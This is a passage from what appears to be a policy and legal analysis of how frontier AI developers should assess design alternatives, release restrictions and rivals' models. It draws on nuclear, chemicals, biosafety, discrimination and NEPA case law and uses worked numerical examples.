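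The court ruled against the group on sabotage. The commission's staff had left sabotage out of their calculations because they thought nobody could estimate its probability, and the court found too little evidence that anyone could. This part of the decision would be a poor precedent for AI, because deliberate misuse is one of the main risks, and a developer who could omit any harm that depends on human intentions would have little left to compare between alternatives.

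Such a study can have limited effect. Six months after the judgment, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Environmental Statement related to the operation of Limerick Generating Station* (1989) added the missing analysis. The staff estimated the cost of each feature and the radiation dose it would prevent. Seven features passed a threshold of $1,000 per person-rem (a dose of one rem to one person), and the plant already had two of them. The staff declined to require the other five, partly because the electricity company's new risk estimates, which the staff had not verified, were about four times lower than the staff's own. They also cited doubts about the features' costs and drawbacks, and left further work to an industry-wide programme.

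The study was quick and put prices on real designs, which is more than any frontier-model law now requires. But five features that passed the staff's own test were then rejected because of unverified figures from the company that would have had to pay for them. An AI regulator that lets a developer revise its risk estimates at the end of the comparison should expect the same result.

### Lead paint and the price of perfect substitutes

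REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, allows some uses of a very dangerous substance only if the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. In 2013 the company DCC Maastricht applied to keep selling two lead pigments for products such as road markings and steel bridges. The pigments can cause cancer and harm human reproduction, but they are bright and durable. The European Commission approved six uses in 2016. Sweden, which had voted against the approval, sued to have it annulled and won.

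The Commission appealed. It conceded that buyers could already get other pigments for these uses, but it had treated any loss of performance as grounds to reject them. In *Commission v Sweden* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a rule would be unlawful. The law exists to get dangerous substances replaced, and requiring replacements to perform just as well would usually prevent that.

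An AI developer who insists that a safer model match the proposed one on every benchmark is applying the Commission's rule. Under that rule, even the small drawbacks that Sharma and colleagues measured would disqualify their filter.

Under the judgment, a company has to show that no suitable alternative is available, but it does not have to remove every doubt. The Commission erred by approving the pigments while it still had serious doubts about whether alternatives were available, then asking users to report on alternatives later. It had also told users to choose the pigments only where nothing else would do, but the Court considered this no real restriction because the law already required it. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by approving a release on condition that the developer study other designs afterwards.

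The pigments stayed on the market even after the Court annulled their approval. EU law lets a company continue an existing use while its application is pending, and the annulment made the application pending again. The approval's limits on tonnage would have lapsed with it, so the Court kept the unlawful decision in force until the Commission made a new one. An AI law would need a better default for models already on sale.

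REACH also addresses alternatives that exist but that the applicant cannot yet adopt. For these, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) describes a substitution plan, which lists the steps towards the safer option and gives a timetable with reasons for the timing. The plan may include research. A developer could write one for a design that came too late for the current model but might be ready for the next.

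### The same question, or the same benefit?

*Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) covered American funding for experiments that make dangerous pathogens more contagious or more deadly. One condition for funding was that there be no "feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" with less risk. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) copied this condition word for word into its own review framework.

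Which alternatives count depends heavily on the words "same question". Making mutants may be the only direct way to find out which mutations would let a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals, but if the aim is to prepare for a pandemic, better surveillance or a broader vaccine might do as much good. In a 2022 draft, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory board, proposed changing the wording to "scientifically sound alternative ways of obtaining the benefits sought" (NSABB, 2022). Under that wording, an alternative would need to serve the experiment's purpose rather than answer its question, and it would no longer need to be equally effective.

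HHS lists only four projects that went through the review, so the rule was rarely used. For two flu projects in 2018, the reviewers found no equally effective and safer method, and they allowed funding with changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. They judged the dangerous parts of the other two, from 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed. It is unclear from the published account whether they did so because a better method existed, so neither project is a clear example of the alternatives rule stopping an experiment.

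The rule is no longer in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes a 2024 policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and an executive order, issued the day before that date, that told officials to revise or replace it. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) now replaces both. It bans federal money for the most dangerous experiments and requires a risk-benefit assessment for those that might prove dangerous, but it contains no test of whether a safer method exists. It does require researchers to plan changes to a borderline experiment, but only those needed to keep it outside the ban.

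### How long to search for a better algorithm

Discrimination law has produced the only substantial mathematical work on finding alternative designs. Under the main American employment discrimination statute, a worker can challenge a practice that disadvantages a group, and the employer can defend it as necessary for the job. The worker can still win by identifying a less unequal practice that meets the employer's need but that the employer refuses to adopt. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but workers can still sue.

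In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black and colleagues apply this idea to models that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. Developers can usually train many models that are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes, and some of these models will treat groups more equally than others. A company that trains only one model has therefore probably missed a fairer one that would serve it just as well. Black and colleagues conclude that companies should have a duty to make a reasonable search for fairer models, because outsiders lack the data and access to do it.

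Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) studied lending data with a method that either finds a less discriminatory model within set limits on performance or proves that none exists. They found avoidable disparities in realistic cases. But the method can prove that no better model exists only among linear models, which add up weighted facts about an applicant, and nobody can produce a similar proof for a frontier model.

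Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), prove that the general problem of searching for a less discriminatory algorithm is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases in a reasonable time. They also show that methods that need little computation often find good alternatives. The hardness result is a reason not to require the best design, but it does little to justify skipping the search.

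Their statistical result is at least as useful for AI safety. Someone with past data can nearly always construct a model that would have been fairer on that data, but it may be no fairer to new people. A frontier developer has the same problem if it tries twenty safeguards against one set of attacks and reports the best score. Some of the best safeguard's lead will be luck, so the developer needs a fresh set of attacks for the final comparison.

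Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study when to stop searching for a better model. They treat repeated retraining as a search and use each new model as evidence of how much improvement is left. Their method gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on what further searching would gain, and a company could show that limit to a court.

A bank can retrain a credit model hundreds of times. A frontier developer can't do that with its largest model, but it can run the search on small models and on the parts that are cheap to change, such as filters and the later stages of training. The stopping rule can also be simple. If a small trial uses resources worth 0.5 in the units of the worked example and has a 20% chance of finding a design that scores 5 higher, the expected gain is 1, so the trial is worth running. Once the chance of success falls below 10%, the expected gain is less than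 0.5, and the developer can reasonably stop and report why.

### A four-part test

Taken together, these laws and results suggest four things to ask about a proposed design alternative.

An alternative design should count as available if a competent developer could build it in time to serve the purpose. As in product liability, it doesn't need a working prototype, but it should be more than a sketch. A design that fails this test only because it needs another year or two belongs in something like a substitution plan.

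*Does it have a comparable function?* The lead pigment case shows why "comparable" cannot mean "equal". The advisory board's draft suggests measuring function by the benefits people want rather than by the original design's exact output. This question should exclude only designs that clearly do not serve the purpose. Smaller losses of function belong in the estimate of benefits, and a developer who also used them to exclude a design would be counting them twice.

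Assessors should check for evidence that a different design would lower risk. The evidence should cover total risk, because a change that prevents one harm can cause another. It should also come from tests that the developer did not use to pick the design.

The developer should state the cost of a safeguard as a figure and compare it with the harm avoided, as the NRC's staff did before they changed course. Calling a safeguard "expensive" does not allow anyone to check the decision.

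Now suppose the developer of the cyber model considers redesigning it by training it to find and repair flaws, filtering collections of attack code out of the training data, and adding a screen that blocks working attacks from its output. The benefit falls from 100 to 90, because some legitimate security work needs working attacks. The harm falls from 40 to 20, and the extra cost is 5. The redesign scores 90 − 20 − 5 = 65, compared with 60 for the original.

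The redesign passes all four parts. Each component exists in some form, the system keeps nine-tenths of its benefit, and the cost is a quarter of the harm avoided. The weak point is the evidence that the redesign would halve the harm. It must cut harm from 40 to 25 or less to match the original. If it removed only a third of the harm, it would score about 58, which is worse than the original. A reviewer should therefore spend most of the available time on the estimate of harm reduction.

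The 2017 pathogen rule would have excluded this redesign at once, because 90 is less than 100.

The timing of the comparison can reverse the result. If a training run costs 30, as in the earlier example, and the developer compares the two designs before training, the cost applies to both and the redesign keeps its lead of 5.

| Option considered after training | Benefit | Harm | Further cost | Score |
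|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the model as built | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Train the redesigned model instead | 90 | 20 | 35 | 35 |

Once the original system has been trained, the redesign requires a second training run, which lowers its score to 35. The developer could still add the screen without retraining. It would be right to reject the full redesign, but only because it considered the alternative too late.

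Combining safeguards can give a worse result than using one alone. Restricted release of the original model scores 72, which is still higher than the redesign. If the developer combined the two, and the redesign again removed a tenth of the benefit and half of the harm, the score would be 72 − 4 − 5 = 63, lower than either option alone. Vetting customers would already have removed most of the harm that the redesign prevents, but the redesign's drawbacks would remain. A rule that required every available safeguard would therefore give a worse result here than one that required a comparison.

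### Designs that nobody has tested

A developer can't reasonably refuse to compare its proposed model with a safer design just because the safer design hasn't been built. Before training, the proposed model doesn't exist either, and the developer predicts its abilities from smaller models and commits a great deal of money based on that prediction. Similar predictions about a safer design shouldn't be dismissed as worthless. The comparison should still leave out numerical estimates for a frontier-scale Scientist AI, because any number given today would be invented, and a short assessment is better than one full of invented numbers.

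The Limerick case offers a sensible way to divide the work between outsiders and developers. The licensing board first turned the citizens' group away because it had not identified a specific, cost-effective feature for a specific kind of accident. An appeal board thought this was too much to ask, because the group could cite studies the commission itself had funded. For AI, an outsider who cites a credible trial of a design could oblige the developer to respond. The developer, which has the staff and the computers, would then work out what that design would mean for its own model.

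How much detail the developer gives on each alternative can depend on the evidence available. Screens and data filters have published test results, so the developer can estimate their effects numerically. For a Scientist AI, the developer could write a page on which parts exist, what they would have to do to serve the stated purpose, and which experiment would show whether they can. If the developer has the means to run that experiment, including a schedule for it would prevent the developer from reusing the same page for every new model.

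Requiring companies to assess distant designs can't create a research field, and a company may write about such a design without any intention of building it. Evidence about these designs will have to come mainly from publicly funded research or from organisations like LawZero. The requirement would at least ensure that people inside the companies read any good results.

### Who chooses the architecture

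The other serious objection is that regulators would end up designing AI systems, which they are badly equipped to do. This looks unlikely on the reactor model, where the commission had to study design alternatives but required none of them. If anything, that outcome suggests the opposite worry, that the regulator will defer to whatever the company has already built.

The objection is stronger under a law like REACH, which prohibits some uses when a suitable alternative exists. Someone then has to decide how much lost performance is acceptable, and the European Commission argued that it could not judge any alternative without first making that decision. For a general model with thousands of uses, an official who sets the acceptable loss at 5% or 20% may in effect be choosing between architectures. The dispute over Upstart, an online lender, shows that the decision is hard even for a model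 with a single task. A law firm that monitored the company's lending proposed a model with smaller racial disparities and slightly lower accuracy. Upstart would not adopt it, and the monitoring ended in 2024 without agreement on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up.

An official preference for one design could also make the industry less safe. If every developer adopted the same approved screen, one way of defeating it would work on all their models at once, whereas different screens would probably fail at different times.

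A legislature can reduce both problems by defining the duty around functions and harms. It could require the developer to consider ways to limit what the model knows, limit what it can do without a person, and let others inspect more of its reasoning, while leaving the developer to propose the designs. The regulator could return an assessment that left out one of these without giving a reason, but it could not tell the developer which technique to use. Before seeing the results, the developer would also set its own figure for how much lost performance is acceptable, and it would have to defend that figure by describing which users would lose what.

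## What other developers offer or would do

Other developers control the remaining alternatives. Arguments about these competitors usually rest on one of three claims, each of which needs different evidence:

- *A safer model already meets the need.* This is a reason to hold back, or to release to fewer people. A regulator can check it by testing products already on sale.
- *Similar risk already exists, so this model adds little.* This is a reason to release. It depends on what attackers can do with the tools they have now.
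- *If we hold back, a rival will release something worse.* This is also a reason to release, but it is a forecast of another company's decisions.

A dangerous model that anyone can download is evidence about today's risk, but it shows little about what a particular competitor will release next spring.

### Options that someone else controls

The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Morton* (1972), about oil and gas leases off Louisiana, is an early American decision on options outside the assessor's power. In its impact statement, the Interior Department listed ending the limits on oil imports as an alternative, but did not study the effects because the subject raised questions such as national security. The government argued that an agency had to discuss only options it could adopt itself.

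The judges disagreed. An alternative had to be reasonably available, but not necessarily to the department itself. The lease sale was part of a national energy plan, and the impact statement would go to the President and Congress, who could change the import limits. The court also said the department could not ignore an option merely because it would meet only part of the need, since a partial substitute might allow a smaller sale.

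The duty had limits. The department wanted the sale to relieve a shortage in the mid-1970s, so it did not have to say more about oil shale or geothermal power, which would contribute little before 1980. The court ruled out any "crystal ball" inquiry and gave repeal of the antitrust laws as an example of a change too remote to discuss at length. Judge MacKinnon, who dissented in part, would also have excused the department from discussing the import limits. He thought it unrealistic to replace offshore oil with imports, because the country would then depend wholly on foreign producers.

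A rival's model that is already on the market easily meets the court's standard, since customers can buy it without waiting for Congress. A rival's model that suits hospitals but not banks could also justify a narrower release. But the court's point about who reads the statement is harder to apply to AI, because a developer's board cannot choose to sell a competitor's product the way the President could choose imports over drilling. The comparison is most useful to someone who can refuse or narrow the release, such as a regulator, so it would achieve less under a law like California's.

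Studying outside options can also help the company or agency making the proposal. The government's lawyers suggested that the department had assumed extra imports would do no environmental harm. But the court noticed that the impact statement had described routine pollution from tankers and other ships as far worse than spills from drilling. A proper comparison might therefore have strengthened the case for the leases. It might do the same for a developer whose safeguards are better than its competitors'.

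### What a release adds

Suppose the developer of the cyber model withholds it. Let *s* be the share of its use that would move to a rival's model, and let *R* and *Q* be the rival's harm and benefit if all of that use moved. If *H* and *B* are the harm and benefit of the developer's own general release, then

added harm = *H* − *sR*

added benefit = *B* − *sQ*.

In the worked example, *H* is 40 and *B* is 100. Suppose the rival's model is worse in both respects, with *R* = 50 and *Q* = 90.

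| Share of use that would move (*s*) | Added harm | Added benefit | Net | Net if only the harm is discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 46 | 36 | 90 |
| 1 | −10 | 10 | 20 | 110 |

With no rival, general release is worth 60, as before. If 60% of the use would move to a rival, the rival would cause 30 of harm and bring 54 of benefit without the release, so the release adds only 10 of harm and 46 of benefit. If all of the use would move, the release reduces total harm by 10 but adds only 10 of benefit.

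The last column shows the result when a developer subtracts the rival's harm but still claims the full benefit of 100. The developer would report 90 instead of the correct 36, and 110 instead of the correct 20. The reported value rises as more users have an alternative, even though the true value falls. If customers could get nearly the same service elsewhere, a developer that subtracts the rival's harm must also subtract the benefit the rival would have provided.

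The net figure is (*B* − *H*) − *s*(*Q* − *R*), or 60 − 40*s* with these numbers. A rival therefore strengthens the case for release over not deploying only if *R* is greater than *Q*, that is, if the rival's model would do more harm than good. A model can be worse than the developer's own and still do more good than harm, so the warning that "a rival will release something worse" does not by itself strengthen that case.

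A safer rival can turn the result negative. If *R* were 10 and 80% of the use would move, general release would add 32 of harm and 28 of benefit, for a net of −4. A developer that compared its model with a world without competitors would still report 60.

Using a single *s* for all users is a simplification, because attackers may switch more readily than hospitals if they care less about contracts and reliability. If 90% of the harmful use but only 60% of the good use would move, the net would be 51 instead of 36. An assessor who has evidence on the two groups should use separate shares. The formulas also assume that the rival's plans are fixed. If one company's launch leads a rival to launch sooner, with less testing, some of the resulting harm should be counted in *H*.

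### When similar risk already exists

Marginal risk is easiest to measure against tools that already exist. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a framework that starts with a specific threat, then examines the risk and the defences without the model, and finally looks for evidence that the model makes a difference. For the cyber model, the developer could have two groups of equally skilled people attack the same practice network, one with existing tools and the other with those tools and the new model. Showing only that an existing tool can find the same kind of flaw would be much weaker evidence about marginal risk, because the new model might find it faster or help less skilled people find it.

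A sound measurement of marginal risk can still mislead if the baseline rises with every release. Suppose each of eight models adds 5 units of harm to what the one before it made possible. Eight assessments could each report a small marginal risk while the total rose to 40. A developer should therefore report both the harm its model could do and the harm it would add.

### Coal from other mines

The claim that someone else would cause the harm anyway has long been made in disputes over fossil fuels. The Tenth Circuit's *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017) concerned four coal leases in Wyoming that would keep two mines, which produced about a fifth of the country's coal, open for several more years. Burning coal from the leases would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, or roughly 6% of national emissions in 2008.

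The bureau concluded in its impact statement that refusing the leases would probably not reduce emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal. This is equivalent to setting *s* at 1 in the formula. E&E News described the ruling as the first major federal appeals court decision to address this theory directly.

The court rejected the assumption because the bureau had given no evidence for it, such as how much coal other mines could produce or at what price, and because it contradicted basic economics. Losing that much supply would tend to raise the price, and power companies would then burn less coal. In a government forecast the bureau relied on, coal use in 2030 was 16% lower when the price was 52% higher. The bureau had also written that the replacement coal would be "more costly". Judge Baldock did not join the majority's remarks on climate science but agreed with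 its economics.

Even a small error in *s* would have mattered. If other mines had replaced 95% of the coal, with the same emissions per ton, refusing the leases would have prevented about 19 million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

The court did not require the bureau to use a computer model, although one was available. It ordered a corrected impact statement but left the leases in place, and companies were already mining three of them. The bureau drafted its *Wright Area Coal Leasing 10th Circuit Court Remand Environmental Assessment* (2018) the following year.

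AI differs from coal in ways that push *s* in both directions. A mine must dig more coal to serve more customers, often at a higher cost, whereas copying a model costs almost nothing. Users can also download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and run it on their own computers. On the other hand, the replacement coal was already in the ground, while an equivalent model may not exist for months.

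The precedent may also be weaker now. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope of impact statements. A legislature that wants AI developers to support their claims about rivals should write that requirement into the law.

### How soon a rival would catch up

Measurements of how far competitors lag can set an upper limit on *s*. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Amodei's more recent estimate for Chinese companies was similar. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average, though that figure is now more than a year old.

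If the cyber model is useful for 20 months and an equivalent rival arrives after seven, users can switch to the rival only in the last 13 months. At most 13/20 of the use can move, so *s* cannot exceed 0.65. *s* will be lower if some people stay with older tools.

This matters most for restricted release, because the people it excludes cause a disproportionate share of the harm. Under general release, they account for 20 of the benefit and 32 of the harm. If they all moved to the rival, and its benefits and harms were divided among users in the same proportions, they would get 18 of benefit and cause 40 of harm. Restricted release would then be worth 72 + 18 − 40 = 50, less than the 60 for general release.

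For other values of *s*, restricted release is worth 72 − 22*s*, so it stops being the better option once *s* passes about 0.55. The table assumes that every excluded user switches as soon as the rival's model appears.

| Rival's lag | Highest possible *s* | General release | Permanent restriction | Restriction until the rival arrives, then general release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.85 | 60 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
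| 7 months | 0.65 | 60 | 57.7 | 64.2 |
| 12 months | 0.40 | 60 | 63.2 | 67.2 |

A rival that is seven months behind can thus defeat the case for permanent restriction without defeating the case for restriction. The developer gets the best result of the three by restricting the model while it has a lead and releasing it generally afterwards. (That is before counting anything it learns or repairs in the meantime.)

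The three-month row holds only if a competitor has a similar model and would release it to everyone. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their strongest cyber abilities from the general public, and a rival that does the same offers excluded users very little. The lag figures also come from broad measures of ability, and a model that matches another on average may still be worse at finding software flaws or have weaker safeguards. The developer should repeat its own cyber tests on the leading rival models before claiming that they are equivalent.

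### Two developers who each add nothing

Suppose two developers have identical models, either of which would bring 100 units of benefit and 40 units of harm if everyone used it. Each is sure that the other will release, so each sets *s* at 1 and calculates an added harm of 40 − 40 = 0. Both release, users split between the two models, and the total harm is 40 units. Neither developer's assessment counts any of this harm as added, even though both forecasts were correct.

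Each developer's added benefit is also zero, so an honest assessment would give neither developer a public-interest reason to release. But each has a commercial reason, because it loses its customers if it holds back alone.

Restricted release has the same problem. If only one developer restricts its model, the excluded users switch to the other developer's model and still produce 20 of benefit and 32 of harm. The total is then 72 + 20 − 32 = 60, the same as under general release. If both restrict, the total is 72, a gain of 12 that neither company could find by studying only its own decision.

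A programmatic assessment, which covers a whole programme or industry before individual projects are assessed, could find alternatives that an assessment of one project would miss. The judges in *Morton* pointed out that an official with broad responsibility could have studied all the options for the energy crisis when the President announced his plan. Nobody had, so that duty fell to the Interior Department, which took the first step in carrying out the plan. The ruling on the breeder reactor programme also rested partly on the idea that statements about single facilities would leave out the larger choice about the programme.

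For AI, a government agency could collect each developer's test results, safeguards and expected release dates. It would then compare general release by everyone, restricted release by everyone and some staggered plans. The agency could also publish estimates of *s*, *R* and *Q* for developers to use in their own assessments, and developers would explain any departure from those estimates. This would stop two companies from relying on each other's releases without anyone noticing.

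The study would have to be quick. NEPA's 2023 amendments let agencies rely on a programmatic assessment for five years without re-evaluating it, unless circumstances change substantially. For frontier AI, even six months of such reliance might be too long. A procedural duty would also leave both developers free to proceed with general release after the agency had published the better plan, although they could no longer claim that their decisions made no difference.

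Developers should not have to wait for the agency, just as the Interior Department could not. Until a programmatic assessment exists, each developer can publish its full *H* as well as *H* − *sR*. In the example, both companies would report a full *H* of 40. Adding the two figures would overstate the harm, but that is a less dangerous mistake than seeing two zeros and concluding that there is no harm.

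### How rules and company policies treat rivals

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, both limit when a developer can excuse a risk because it already exists. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information that a model outputs if the public can find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Foundation models are a broad category of general-purpose AI that includes frontier models, so a developer can cite a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot. This keeps the baseline of existing risk from rising with each model release and stops two developers from citing each other's models as excuses. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not settle how to treat a model that carries out an attack by itself.

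The federal bill covers help with a weapon only if the help is "not publicly available", and that phrase has no exception for foundation models. A developer could argue that help from a model anyone can download is publicly available. A court would probably reject the argument, because accepting it would make the careful wording of the exclusion nearly pointless, but Congress could remove the doubt with a few words.

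Counting the harm in full can also create the opposite error. If a regulator applied the bill's net-benefit test with *s* at 0.6 and discounted only the benefit, the release would score 46 − 40 = 6, although its actual contribution is 36. The regulator should compare either the full harm with the full benefit or the added harm with the added benefit.

The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer do less assessment of a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. The developer must know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, which in practice favours its own earlier models. This comparison is sensible because a predecessor's safety is evidence about the new model's safety, but it gives no reason to accept a model because a competitor's is dangerous.

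The companies' own policies cite rivals' behavior more openly as a justification. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company's main reason for changing this was a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that slows down alone loses ground to less careful ones. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

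Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets conditions for this kind of argument. They apply if the risk from AI across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk. The company must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its judgement, what benefits come from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The policy also commits Anthropic to acknowledging risks that are significant in absolute terms even when the marginal risk is small. This is roughly the double reporting needed in the two-developer example.

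A separate part of the policy commits Anthropic to delay if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. This applies only to models that can automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If the evidence is unclear, Anthropic may still delay but has not promised to. In the policy, Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

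OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has actually changed, announce the adjustment, and find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. The requirements therefore stay the same when the evidence is unclear, and a forecast of what a rival might do is not enough to change them.

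Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. Safeguards only slightly better than the weakest competitor's would satisfy the last condition, which is one reason for concern. The condition on overall risk is the real protection, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the framework was under revision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the framework and linked to the 2025 announcement. No replacement for the clause is known.

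OpenAI's approach is the better model for a law because it is closer to the rule in *WildEarth*. Anyone who relies on a rival's conduct should have to show what that conduct is.

### Secrets, competition law and foreign models

A developer can test rival models already on the market by buying access and running its usual tests. Forecasting what rivals would do is harder because developers do not know their competitors' plans. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited its recent training pause as the kind of decision it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A company in that position cannot confidently set *s* at 1.

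It can still usefully run the calculation with *s* at both 0 and 1. In the example, general release beats not deploying either way, by 60 or by 20, so the regulator can compare those two options without secret information. Only the choice between general and restricted release depends on *s*. To inform that choice, each developer could give the regulator its plans in confidence. The FRONTIER Act would already require rules for handling outside assessors' reports securely and protecting trade secrets, and Congress could extend those rules to release plans.

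Competition law is a reason for developers to send this information to an agency instead of to each other. Developers that shared their launch dates with each other, or agreed to hold back, could face claims of illegal collusion even if their motive was safety. Separate reports to a regulator involve no such agreement. The regulator should publish only combined findings, since a forecast that one company will launch in March would help another time its own release. According to InfoCom, OpenAI wants shared standards that would let developers keep building more capable models without putting more cautious developers at a disadvantage, but leaves open how governments would enforce them. A statute could impose such standards on every developer without a private agreement between them.

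Foreign developers limit what a national law can achieve. A government can regulate a foreign company that sells to its citizens, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants discussions of international standards to cover both open and closed models. Until such standards exist, assessors should treat foreign models as part of the baseline and support their estimates with evidence.

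The evidence should include people who would go without a substitute. A federal agency had forecast that rejecting an Arctic oil project would slightly increase emissions, because other oil would replace it. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that the agency had unlawfully left out the effect on oil consumption abroad. A developer that warns of a foreign competitor should likewise estimate how many of its users would switch, how many would keep their present tools, and how long the foreign model would take to arrive. If it would take seven months, the earlier table suggests that domestic developers could restrict their models for that time and still do better than by releasing them to everyone at once.

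## How wide the duty should be

Four designs, four launch dates and three groups of users give a developer 48 ways to release a single model, before it considers what its rivals might do. Nobody can study all of them, so a law that requires a comparison must also establish which ones to include and who decides.

### How American law ends the list

The U.S. Supreme Court took up the problem in 1978, in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC*. The part of the case about alternatives concerned a nuclear plant at Midland, Michigan, not the Vermont reactor in the case's name. A citizens' group, Saginaw, thought the impact statement should have considered energy conservation, since people who used less electricity might not need the plant. The licensing board had compared the plant only with other ways of generating power and called conservation "beyond our province". The D.C. Circuit sided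 with the group in 1976. It held that once a comment had drawn enough attention to an option, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to look into it and explain any decision to drop it.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the word "alternatives" is not self-defining and needs to be "bounded by some notion of feasibility". An agency does not fail in its duty merely by leaving out "every alternative device and thought conceivable by the mind of man". Conservation showed how open-ended the list could become, because almost anything that reduces demand for electricity could count as conservation.

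The Court also made the list of required alternatives depend on when the assessment was done. It called the concept of alternatives "an evolving one", which grows as people come to understand more options, and it judged the board by the information available at the time. Few officials took conservation seriously before the oil shortages of 1973, and the Midland hearings had ended more than a year before federal guidelines contained even a hint of it. For frontier models, the range of known options grows within months, so a list that was complete for one model may be out of date for the next.

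Objectors have to give some reason to study an alternative. The commission asked the Saginaw group only for enough to make reasonable minds inquire further, but the group offered no evidence and declined to explain its point. That burden is fair when objectors can read the plans. But people outside an AI company usually can't tell which designs or release plans it could have chosen, so under the same rule many of the company's options would never come up.

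In 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court gave agencies much more discretion over impact statements. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found it inadequate because it did not fully study the extra drilling and refining that the railway might bring. The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that judges should defer to an agency on what the potential alternatives are and whether they are feasible, so long as its choices "fall within a broad zone of reasonableness". Even if a statement is deficient, a court need not overturn a project's approval unless the agency might have decided differently with a better statement.

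Lower courts have followed the ruling. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm's survey of later decisions, found that judges consistently defer to agencies on the range of alternatives. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted 13 published cases after the ruling and put the agencies' success rate at 92%. According to the American College of Environmental Lawyers, the D.C. Circuit has written that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", or at least should be.

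A court can still reject an assessment for omitting an obvious alternative. Environmental Law Reporter's *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. U.S. Dept. of the Interior* summarises a case in which the Bureau of Land Management had dropped two alternatives to a drilling project, drilling more slowly and emitting less greenhouse gas, without further analysis. The court threw out the impact statement and the approval. Those alternatives closely resemble delaying or redesigning an AI deployment, options a developer would have good commercial reasons to drop.

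The reasons courts defer to agencies apply only partly to an AI company. Like an agency, a developer knows the facts better than a judge does. But a developer has a financial stake in its deployment, and the Surface Transportation Board had none in the railway. A company that picked its own alternatives and received the same deference would face almost no check. If a regulator set the list of alternatives, courts could defer to the regulator instead.

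*Seven County* also lets an agency leave out the effects of separate projects that other people would carry out, such as new oil wells. An AI developer could call a customer's attack on a hospital a separate project and so leave most of the 40 units of harm in the worked example out of the comparison. A drafter who borrows from NEPA should state that the assessment must include misuse by users.

### Rules that could disappear

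For decades, government-wide rules required agencies to explore all reasonable alternatives, including some outside their control. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the withdrawal of those rules on 8 January. The council had issued the rules under President Carter's 1977 order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the council concluded that it could not keep the rules without it.

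By then, more than a dozen departments and agencies had published their own new procedures. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026) describes the template and nonbinding guidance that the council offered them in September 2025. The council expects separate procedures to suit each agency's work better. Some commenters on the withdrawal feared that states would have to learn a different set of rules for every agency they dealt with.

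For AI, this history is a reason to put at least a minimum list of alternatives in the statute. The FRONTIER Act would give its Under Secretary firmer rulemaking power than the council had, because the power would come from Congress. But if one Under Secretary used it to require a comparison of release options, the next could remove the requirement.

### What the developer studied

The European Union largely lets the developer decide which alternatives to consider. Its directive on environmental impact assessment requires a description of the reasonable alternatives "studied by the developer" and the main reasons for the developer's choice. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 7 November 2018*, known as *Holohan*, interpreted an earlier version of the directive, which referred to "main" alternatives.

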